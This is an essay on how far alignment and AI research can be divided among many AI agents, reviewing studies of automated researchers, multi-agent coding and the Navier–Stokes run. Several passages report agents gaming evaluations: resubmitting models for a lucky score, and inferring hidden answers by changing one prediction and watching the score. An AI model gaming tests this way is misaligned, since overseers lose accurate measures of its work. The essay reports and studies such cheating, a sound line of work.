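Each group began with a survey of earlier research, which four other agents had written. An automated researcher then proposed a way to train a small language model out of the failure and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It posted the result for the other four researchers in its group to read, then started on another method. This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

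The score measures how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. It combines three to five benchmarks and falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any of them.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
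| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only large losses. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by about 10 to 12 points in five.

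Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Results were similar in a fairer test, which compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

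Even this work was partly sequential within each failure. If five agents try 160 methods between them, each makes about 32 attempts in a row, and the best scores did rise as the agents made more attempts. A group of 160 agents could make the same number of attempts in the time one attempt takes, but none of them could learn from the others. Such learning probably matters, because when Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

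The ten fixes are also hard to combine. The groups worked on five different models, and training a model out of one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran separate searches for methods that reduced all ten failures at once. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Dividing alignment work by failure is a good way to find promising methods, but someone still has to make them work in the same model.

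This was possible because other researchers had already defined each failure and built tests for it. The April 2026 study of automated researchers by Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise used a problem that a program could score. There is no comparable test for whether a model is telling people everything it knows. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each attempt would take much longer than half an hour.

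### Interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations

Most alignment research falls somewhere between debate theory and the ten-failure study. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Soares considered this the clearest example of divisible work, since many researchers could each study a different part of an artificial mind. A commenter replied that researchers might first need to find the right way to interpret such systems, and that work could be serial.

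Only some of the work on sparse autoencoders can be divided. Once the method existed, teams could search for features in different models without waiting for each other. But Google DeepMind's disappointing results reopened the question of whether these features were the right thing to look for, and having more people catalogue features would not have answered it.

Evaluations also require someone to decide what counts as a failure before the work of writing questions and testing models can be divided among many people. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes benchmarks as a way to translate abstract problems into measurable tasks. Part of this work has to be repeated, because a benchmark becomes less informative as models improve.

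Agent foundations, the attempt to define agents and goals mathematically, is probably the hardest alignment work to divide. Two groups can't split a problem if they disagree about what the problem is. They can share parts of it once somebody proposes a precise conjecture. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of alignment, has published several conjectures that any mathematician could try to prove. But proving one might not show that its concepts are the ones alignment needs.

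### Turning one problem into several

In 2025 UK AISI published a research agenda meant to make alignment work easier to divide. AISI's alignment team starts with a proposal such as debate and sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The team then looks for gaps in the argument and offers them as separate problems to people in other fields. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how this lets researchers work on several gaps at once.

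For debate, the team identified four claims that a developer would have to defend: that training has taught the systems to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the systems will behave similarly once people use them, and that giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety. A theorist can work on the rules of the game while other researchers study whether behaviour changes after training.

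A problem can also become separable if people agree to assume that someone else will solve part of it. For example, UK AISI wants a method for finding the inputs that make a model misbehave. Interpretability researchers can look for one while debate theorists assume it exists and design rules that rely on it.

The team thinks most of its open questions don't depend on one another, and that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field has. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* offers more than £15 million for alignment and AI control research. The 2026 papers on debate give the team's view some support, since several groups worked on related questions in the same year.

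Not all of the agenda was ready to divide. The team said it would follow up on some questions about the 2025 debate method only after publishing the proof. That proof turned out to use the wrong definition of stability, so anyone who had relied on the details of that definition would have had to recheck their work.

Splitting the work is also risky because the plan behind it may fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that debate returns no answer when an argument isn't stable. This is safe, but if most important arguments are unstable, debate won't be much use, and neither will some of the work built on it. UK AISI lists how often instability causes trouble in practice as an open problem.

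One commenter doubted that certain problems could be separated at all. UK AISI wanted debate to work even when human judges make systematic mistakes, and the commenter thought that explaining those mistakes fully might be as big a problem as alignment itself. In reply, the team assumed that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of the questions they might face, and asked more narrowly whether a debate method can detect when those errors could change the answer and report that it is uncertain. A mathematician can work on this question without a theory of human error, though someone still has to find out whether the assumption is realistic.

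UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* expresses the hope that the right definitions will make hard alignment problems approachable, as the concept of entropy did in information theory. The comparison also fits Bensinger's view of the order of the work, since large numbers of engineers could use Claude Shannon's theory to design better codes only after he published it in 1948.

### Signs that a problem is ready to divide

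A problem is more likely to be ready to be divided if people who disagree about the theory would still agree on whether someone had solved it. Debate theorists can check each other's proofs, and Chen and colleagues' agents could compare scores. But two researchers who both want to "understand a model's goals" may not accept the same finding as progress.

The score also has to be hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues' monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a method that the study reported, but a larger group has more chances to find a flaw in the test, so it is worth paying a few people to try to cheat before a thousand compete.

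Work is also easier to divide if a capable outsider can start from a written description. The automated researchers worked from a short briefing and a survey of the literature. If newcomers need months of conversation with one person, that person is probably still forming the idea, and Soares's claim about stacking is likely to hold.

A research group can also judge whether its work can be divided by checking whether recent results changed the question or only improved the answers. If they only improved the answers, more people could probably help. If each result changed the question, a larger team would spend much of its time on questions about to become obsolete. When there are too few results to tell, two people can work on different parts for a month and then try to combine their results. If combining them takes longer than the work itself, the parts still depend on each other.

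For the lie detector, people could already divide up the writing of test questions about plainly false statements, but lies of omission still need a definition. If twenty people wrote questions about omission without a shared definition, each would use their own, and much of their work might be useless once the group chose one.

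## What happens when many AI agents work on one problem

Chen and colleagues assigned five automated researchers to each alignment failure, so their study doesn't show whether fifty would have finished sooner. Other experiments have put from three to 10,000 AI agents on a single problem. Some compared ways of organising the agents, so we can see what slowed them down and what helped.

### Nine agents on an alignment problem

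In their April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment imitated this with two small language models. The weaker model labeled examples, and the stronger model trained on those labels. The agents looked for a training method that would make the stronger model outperform the weaker one. In the main test, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

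The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

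Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, where it could write code and train models. It could also post findings to a shared forum, download other agents' code and submit predictions for scoring without limit.

This is good evidence that the agents were better at the problem than two people tuning existing methods, but we can learn little from it about the benefit of having nine agents. The agents worked about 89 hours each, or about 800 hours in total, while the two people worked 112 hours in total if they kept to eight-hour days. Without a run in which one agent worked for 800 hours, we can't tell how much of the progress came from working in parallel.

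In a second comparison, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents with the same tools. In one team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In the other team, the agents chose their own directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7. With only one team of each kind, some of the difference could be luck.

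To measure how far the agents converged, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families. These included data filtering, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each point:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six agents use self-training and the other three each use something else, the entropy is 1.4 bits, about the same as if the agents were spread evenly over 2.7 families. If all nine use self-training, it is zero. The assigned directions kept the entropy from collapsing. In the team without them it fell quickly, as the agents crowded into self-training and a few other families.

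The main limit on the second team was therefore duplication, and giving each agent a vague instruction removed much of it. More detailed instructions worked less well. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write many specific ideas for the agents to test. Many of these were again forms of self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed. Prescribing a fixed series of steps also made the agents less effective, because they started full experiments before trying an idea in a small test.

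Copying all findings into every agent's workspace worked better than giving the agents a database to search, because the agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to look for. These trials were informal, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of the two teams.

The winning methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Another successful method had scored 0.78 in the main test. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

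The researchers suspect they did not draw out the larger model's judgements well enough, and they tried only one method in one way. But the agents had also tuned their methods to two small models and to a test they could query without limit. Some trained many versions with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. One trick was to change a single prediction and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found.

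The production trial also had to wait until the agents had found a method in their search. Ninety agents might have found it sooner, but they couldn't have learned from its failure on Claude Sonnet 4 until somebody ran the trial.

### Sharing findings without copying each other

Letting agents read each other's work can make duplication worse. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running four agents that were trying to make programs run faster on graphics chips. The agents worked separately, shared their findings, or shared their findings with each in a different research role. All three arrangements produced working programs in seven cases.

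Sharing alone produced a faster program than separate work in five of the seven cases and a slower one in the other two, by 13% and 31%. Sharing with different roles produced the fastest program in all seven cases, with running times 2 to 28% shorter than those from separate work. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once, but this result is unlikely to be luck. If the arrangement made no difference and the cases were independent, the chance that sharing with different roles would be fastest in all seven is about 1 in 2,200.

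*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports a similar problem with sharing in a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. The agents shared a server for their papers and created 229 chat rooms. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models, and agents from the same model family tended to miss the same errors.

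The agents also built on each other's work less than one might expect, with chains of citations no longer than chance would produce. In the most popular subject, 20% of the agents' 125 main studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The comparison is unfair to the agents, since the human papers had all passed review at major conferences. But it suggests that hundreds of agents can produce a lot of careful work without extending a line of research very far.

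Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. When agents read each other's solutions, their proposals become more alike immediately, but the benefit of spreading improvements builds up over a long run. A short experiment can therefore record most of the harm from sharing and little of the benefit.

### Four agents for the price of one

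Tan and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same amount of money on a problem. In the first, one agent spent the whole budget in a single long session. In the second, four agents divided the budget and worked separately. In the third, four agents worked as a team and could open each other's attempts and scores as files, but could not message each other directly. The team restarted three times, and each time the researchers' software ended every session, deleted everything except the best attempt so far, and gave that attempt to four new agents.

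All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each run cost $20, except for the task on a simulated chip, where each cost $40. The results are averages of three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing rectangles on a grid (score, higher is better) | 795,000 | 964,000 | 1,103,000 |
| Speeding up a program on a simulated chip (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
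| Visiting squares on a grid in few moves (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model in five minutes (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents did better than one on three tasks and no better on the fourth. They would also finish much sooner, since each had a quarter of the budget. Some of their advantage may come from shorter sessions. An agent's model has to process the session's history at every turn, so later turns use more of the budget, and four short sessions can fit in more attempts than one long one.

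All three arrangements eventually stopped making much progress. In the second half of their budget, the separate agents improved their rectangle score by only 1.2%. As a session grew longer, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. On the rectangle task, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart. On the chip task, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced nothing to test, and almost all of those turns ended with the agent declaring a plateau. One agent stopped at 1,710 cycles and wrote that this was the practical limit. It later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

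An agent working alone also slows down this way, so the cause isn't order, coordination or duplication between agents. The agents seem to become anchored to what they have already tried. Adding more of them doesn't help much if they all keep their histories.

The table can't isolate the effect of restarts, because the team differed from the separate agents in two ways. Tan and colleagues therefore took groups that had reached a plateau on the rectangle task and gave every agent 30 more attempts. Restarting from the best attempt produced larger gains than continuing the same sessions in all three arrangements. It raised the gain from 1.4% to 9.2% for a communicating team, at about 60% of the cost, from 1.9% to 7.0% for separate agents, and from 1.6% to 4.5% for a single agent. The team's lead over the separate agents is uncertain, because its result varied a lot over its three repetitions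 (a standard deviation of 6.9 points).

One run on the chip task shows how restarting and sharing can work together. Before a restart, the team had reached 1,201 cycles and was cutting only a few at a time. A new agent then tried a much larger change. Its first version took 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. It then borrowed a small trick from another agent's code and reached 1,136. The agent might not have tried the change if it had had a long history of failures, and it might have abandoned the change if it had been working alone.

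Work with restarts is still sequential because each round begins with the best result of the round before, so the team went through four stages in order. On the rectangle task, its gains shrank from 11.2% after the first restart to 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third, as we would expect if there were fewer improvements left to find as the score approached its maximum.

### Time saved and money spent

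An older experiment, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), measured how quickly separate groups of agents progress when they can read one another's papers. The agents worked in automated laboratories, where they reviewed earlier work, ran experiments and wrote papers. They looked for better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 70.2% of the problems without any special technique.

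A single laboratory that could read its own earlier papers reached 76.2% after 23 papers. Three laboratories working in parallel, with access to each other's papers, reached it after seven. If that means seven papers each, the three wrote 21 in total. At an average of about 1.4 hours per paper, they would have needed less than ten hours instead of 29, a speedup of about three with hardly any wasted work.

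The benefit of the extra spending shrank over time. By the time every laboratory had written 40 papers, the three had spent $279.60 and reached 79.8%, while the single laboratory had spent $92 and reached 78.2%. A score near 78% on 500 questions has a standard error of almost two points, so the difference could be due to chance. Schmidgall and Moor also found that the laboratories sometimes ran overlapping experiments, because they could see each other's work only once a paper was finished.

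The experiment also shows that some progress depends on building on earlier work. When Schmidgall and Moor stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers, its performance levelled off at about 74% after about ten papers. Thirty more papers hardly helped, because none could build on the others. A laboratory that could read its past work kept improving past that level.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closer to a clean measurement of speed, because they timed how long groups of different sizes took to reach the same target. They gave each AI agent a two-armed robot and asked it to develop a program for a manual task. The agents could copy or combine each other's code. One agent needed roughly five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, and eight needed about two. For inserting pins into small holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to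 about 40 minutes.

Eight agents were therefore about 2.5 times as fast as one on the first task and at least 2.25 times as fast on the second. This corresponds to a crowding exponent of about 0.4 in the idea production function. Because every agent had its own robot, this exponent is for adding agents and equipment together. The times are approximate and cover only two tasks, and the exponent might be quite different with 80 robots.

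Coordination explains part of the shortfall. In larger groups, agents spent more time summarising what the others had done and less time operating their robots, and each robot was idle more of the time. The text the agents processed per minute grew roughly in proportion to group size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight.

### Tasks that a team does worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether a team of agents gets more done than one agent with the same total computation. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and organisation. Either one agent worked alone, or several agents worked separately and pooled their answers, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator.

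| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to a single agent, so the best team on financial analysis succeeded 63% of the time. The average change across all tasks and team types was close to zero.

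Records of the agents' actions help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news about a merger while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't do any of them in enough depth.

To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents were unnecessary. The steps still had to happen in order, and the team used much of its computation on messages about them.

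The Minecraft results reflect two of the limits. The steps had to be done in order, so the extra agents had nothing useful to do, and coordination made the team worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues held the total computation fixed, so a team with a larger budget might fall less far behind one agent, and the experiment doesn't measure how much time a team saves. A team that does slightly worse on software bugs could still be worth using if it finishes in a third of the time.

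Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since a single agent succeeded at 63% of them and the best team still did slightly better. The models were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. The contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft seems more reliable than the threshold, because the recorded steps explain it.

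### AI agents and Brooks's law

A new copy of an AI model needs little of the training that Brooks's newcomers needed, but it has to learn the current state of the project, perhaps many times, because each session starts with no memory of the last. Even so, in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the new arrivals were more productive than the agents they replaced. Large programming projects are a harder test because everyone's code has to work together.

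*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. To avoid duplication, each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of independent tests to pass, because each agent could take a different failing test.

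Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was effectively one large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, getting no further than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different set of files. As with the clicking dials on Simon's safe, the agents could find out which parts of their answer were wrong. Some remaining bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding them took another technique.

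The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor, although they relied on GCC for one stage of booting it on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests.

Claiming tasks can also become a bottleneck. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports on experiments at Cursor, a maker of programming tools. The agents used a shared file to record who was doing what. Only one agent could change the file at a time, and some held on to it for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, the same slowdown would occur if between 30% and 47% of the work had to be done one step at a time, although the programming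 itself didn't have to be done that way.

After Cursor removed the lock, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because nobody was in charge. Cursor then divided them into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed one task at a time without talking to other workers. Hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts, and in close to a week they wrote more than a million lines of a web browser. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but the new structure shows that much of the earlier waiting came from how Cursor had organised the agents. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check and combine the others' work, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

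Liang expects AI to make coordination between people harder. In that paper's model, every person directs agents that multiply their output, and everyone else has to fit the additional output into their own work. The cost of adding one more person is then

β + γτ

where τ is each person's output with AI, β is the ordinary cost of coordinating with a colleague, and γ is the cost of integrating each unit of that colleague's output. Better agents raise τ, so they raise the cost of each new colleague. Liang predicts that organisations will move to smaller teams and estimates that five engineers with agents can match fifty without them. This follows from the assumptions of the model, which has no measurements behind it. The experience at Cursor suggests that γ can be small when agents handle conflicts themselves.

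The evidence so far doesn't settle how widely Brooks's law applies to agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which performance levelled off or fell as the number of agents grew. The explanations given in those studies are repeated work, too little variety and coordination overhead. In the two programming projects, however, a better test or a better division of roles let the same kind of agent work in much larger numbers.

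### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest run on a single problem was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though credit for it is disputed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started groups of agents on 1 September on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group.

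The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and settling any one of them is enough. In versions A and B, smooth flows always stay smooth, while in C and D a flow can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to different groups of agents, so some looked for a proof while others looked for a counterexample. It also encouraged groups to try different approaches. As with the nine alignment agents, the organisers assigned directions to keep the agents from all pursuing the same idea.

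The first important result came from a smaller group of nearly 100 agents, which worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a flow that breaks down with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the large problems. It moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others.

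One of the groups that received these findings solved the problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. The group had around 10,000 agents working at once. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

Even with so many agents, some steps had to wait for others. OpenAI moved its agents only after it had the Euler result, and it could share each group's findings only after the group had produced them. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, they took about 50 of the 88 hours, leaving about 38 for the enlarged effort. Starting with 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes would not have given them the Euler solution on the first day. OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model during the run, so some of the later progress may have come from the model rather than the number of agents.

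The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If there were 10,000 agents throughout, each sent an average of about 270 messages, or three an hour. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, which is roughly 18 pairs per message, although a single message can have many readers. The agents clearly didn't each keep up with all the others, as they would in Brooks's worst case. OpenAI reduced the need for messages by dividing the agents into groups and summarising each group's work for the rest.

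OpenAI hasn't said how much of the work was duplicated. It put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes.

Most of the 372 other results OpenAI has reported came from single agents. When one agent can solve a problem, a company can run thousands of agents on thousands of problems with almost no coordination. It then gets many more results but none of them sooner, as in Gustafson's argument. OpenAI's account doesn't include a smaller run on Navier–Stokes, so it isn't clear whether 1,000 agents would have needed a few more days or would never have found the proof.

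## How far a large supply of AI researchers can shorten the calendar

An AI company can add research labour by running more copies of a model, making each copy think faster, or training a model with better judgement. Forecasts often combine all three into a single count of effective researchers, although these methods shorten the time an agenda takes by very different amounts.

Suppose the crowding exponent λ is 0.5, which is within the range that studies of individual projects suggest. Ten times as many copies then make progress only 3.2 times as fast, because they repeat each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time coordinating. Now suppose the company keeps the same number of copies but each one thinks ten times as fast. They have the same discussions and make the same mistakes as before, in a tenth of the time. If n is the number of copies and s their speed, the rate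 of progress is proportional to

s × n^λ

so ten times the speed gives up to ten times the progress, whatever λ is.

The company gets the full factor of ten only if experiments also run ten times as fast. In the lie-detection agenda, suppose researchers spend three of the chain's six years thinking and writing code, and the other three waiting for experiments. Thinking and coding ten times as fast cuts the chain to 3.3 years, a speedup of 1.8, and no further increase in that speed can bring it below three years. Extra copies don't shorten the chain once there are enough of them to do all the work outside it. Better judgement can reduce the waiting, because researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them.

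### A week, a year or fifty years

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate the combined effect by comparing three imaginary AI companies. All three use the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
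| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best people and run 50 times as fast, so they fit fifty years of thinking into one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff are less skilled and much slower than those at NormalCorp, an ordinary company. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of a year. If losing that much labour slows a company down at least tenfold, they argue, gaining a similar amount should speed one up at least tenfold. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone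 who thinks SlowCorp would achieve very little, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly outpace NormalCorp, has to explain why losing labour matters so much more than gaining it.

The comparison already allows for crowding. NormalCorp has five times as many researchers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. With a crowding exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, each increase makes progress about three times as fast. Since AutomatedCorp's researchers also work 50 times as fast, it would progress about 160 times as fast as NormalCorp, even before counting their greater ability. A guess of a 20-fold speedup therefore implies that AutomatedCorp misses out on most of this gain, presumably because it has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

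The weak point is the assumption that speeding researchers up helps as much as slowing them down hurts. If the lie-detection researchers thought ten times more slowly, their chain would take 33 years, 5.5 times as long as before, but thinking ten times faster gives a speedup of only 1.8. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the same problem with wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundredfold increase in water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is near such a limit, because the computing power it uses grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and adding more remained useful.

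They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. For these aliens, acquiring researchers like AutomatedCorp's would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Without evidence that people happen to be near the limit, we have no more reason than the aliens to expect little from extra speed. This is a good argument against assuming that the limit is close, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

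One reader replied that computing power had grown gradually, which gave researchers time to adapt. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to work, less time than an ordinary training run takes. If AI companies had always had so few people and so many chips, they would have automated more of the work and designed training runs to finish in a day. Part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp has no matching advantage.

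Another objection is that companies test new ideas at close to full size, because methods that help small models often fail in large ones. The largest models have grown along with computing power, so the number of such tests may hardly have risen since 2012. AutomatedCorp could get around this by aiming for a smaller model. In the comments, a defender of the argument estimated that training with a thousandth of the computing power would set the company back a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At 20 times the usual speed, it could make that up in about two and a half months. The critic doubted that researchers can learn enough from small models, since nobody could plausibly have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on ones the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

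Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much abundant AI labour would help. The researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. Some expected large gains from removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising experiments early, while others expected small ones. A six-year chain would take three years at twice the speed and less than four months at 20 times the speed, so the range is too wide to be of much use for planning around a deadline.

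### A limit on useful copies

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that 200,000 researchers can all contribute something. In his July 2026 model, Trammell asks what happens if they can't. He uses the term parallelization technology for the tools and methods that let researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. If R is the research labour and equipment available, and P is the amount that current parallelization technology can use, the useful amount is whichever is smaller:

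min(R, P)

A company with 10,000 AI researchers but methods for using only 1,000 gets as much done as a company with 1,000. It can raise P, the number of researchers it can use, by developing better methods, as Cursor did when it divided its programming agents into planners and workers. But developing these methods is also research, with the same limits. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than P did. If so, past growth is a poor guide to what happens when R, the number of researchers available, rises very suddenly.

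Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and better algorithms let a company increase their number from one million to a hundred million. If the company's methods for using these systems improve at least as fast as their number grows, progress can accelerate as standard growth models predict. If the methods improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If the methods improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

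Trammell gives two reasons why P is finite. One is the serial depth of experiments, which extra chips don't reduce. A company also can't avoid running experiments in sequence by trying every possible parameter setting at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit. With today's technology, storing all those settings would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

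The need for coordination also limits how much a large supply of AI researchers can shorten the calendar. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine them. At present, copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, developers may eventually train copies whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do.

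Coordination should still be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies start with the same weights (the parameters set by training) and can receive the same context, meaning the project text another copy is working from. They don't need years of education before they can read a colleague's code or experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects P to jump when AI systems replace human researchers. But the jump happens only once, and the number of copies will eventually pass the new limit too if it keeps growing fast enough.

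Trammell's proposed NanoGPT test could also measure P by showing where extra agents stop helping and how far better coordination tools move that point. He suggests studying the order of past improvements to NanoGPT as well. If each one works without the others, several teams could have found them at the same time. If some help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

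### Fewer copies, running faster

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance once it automates its own research, offered a counterargument in an earlier debate about such forecasts. If extra copies add little, a company can run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose a copy that runs ten times as fast needs ten times as many chips. Replacing 1,000 copies with 100 fast ones then multiplies progress by

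10 × 0.1^λ

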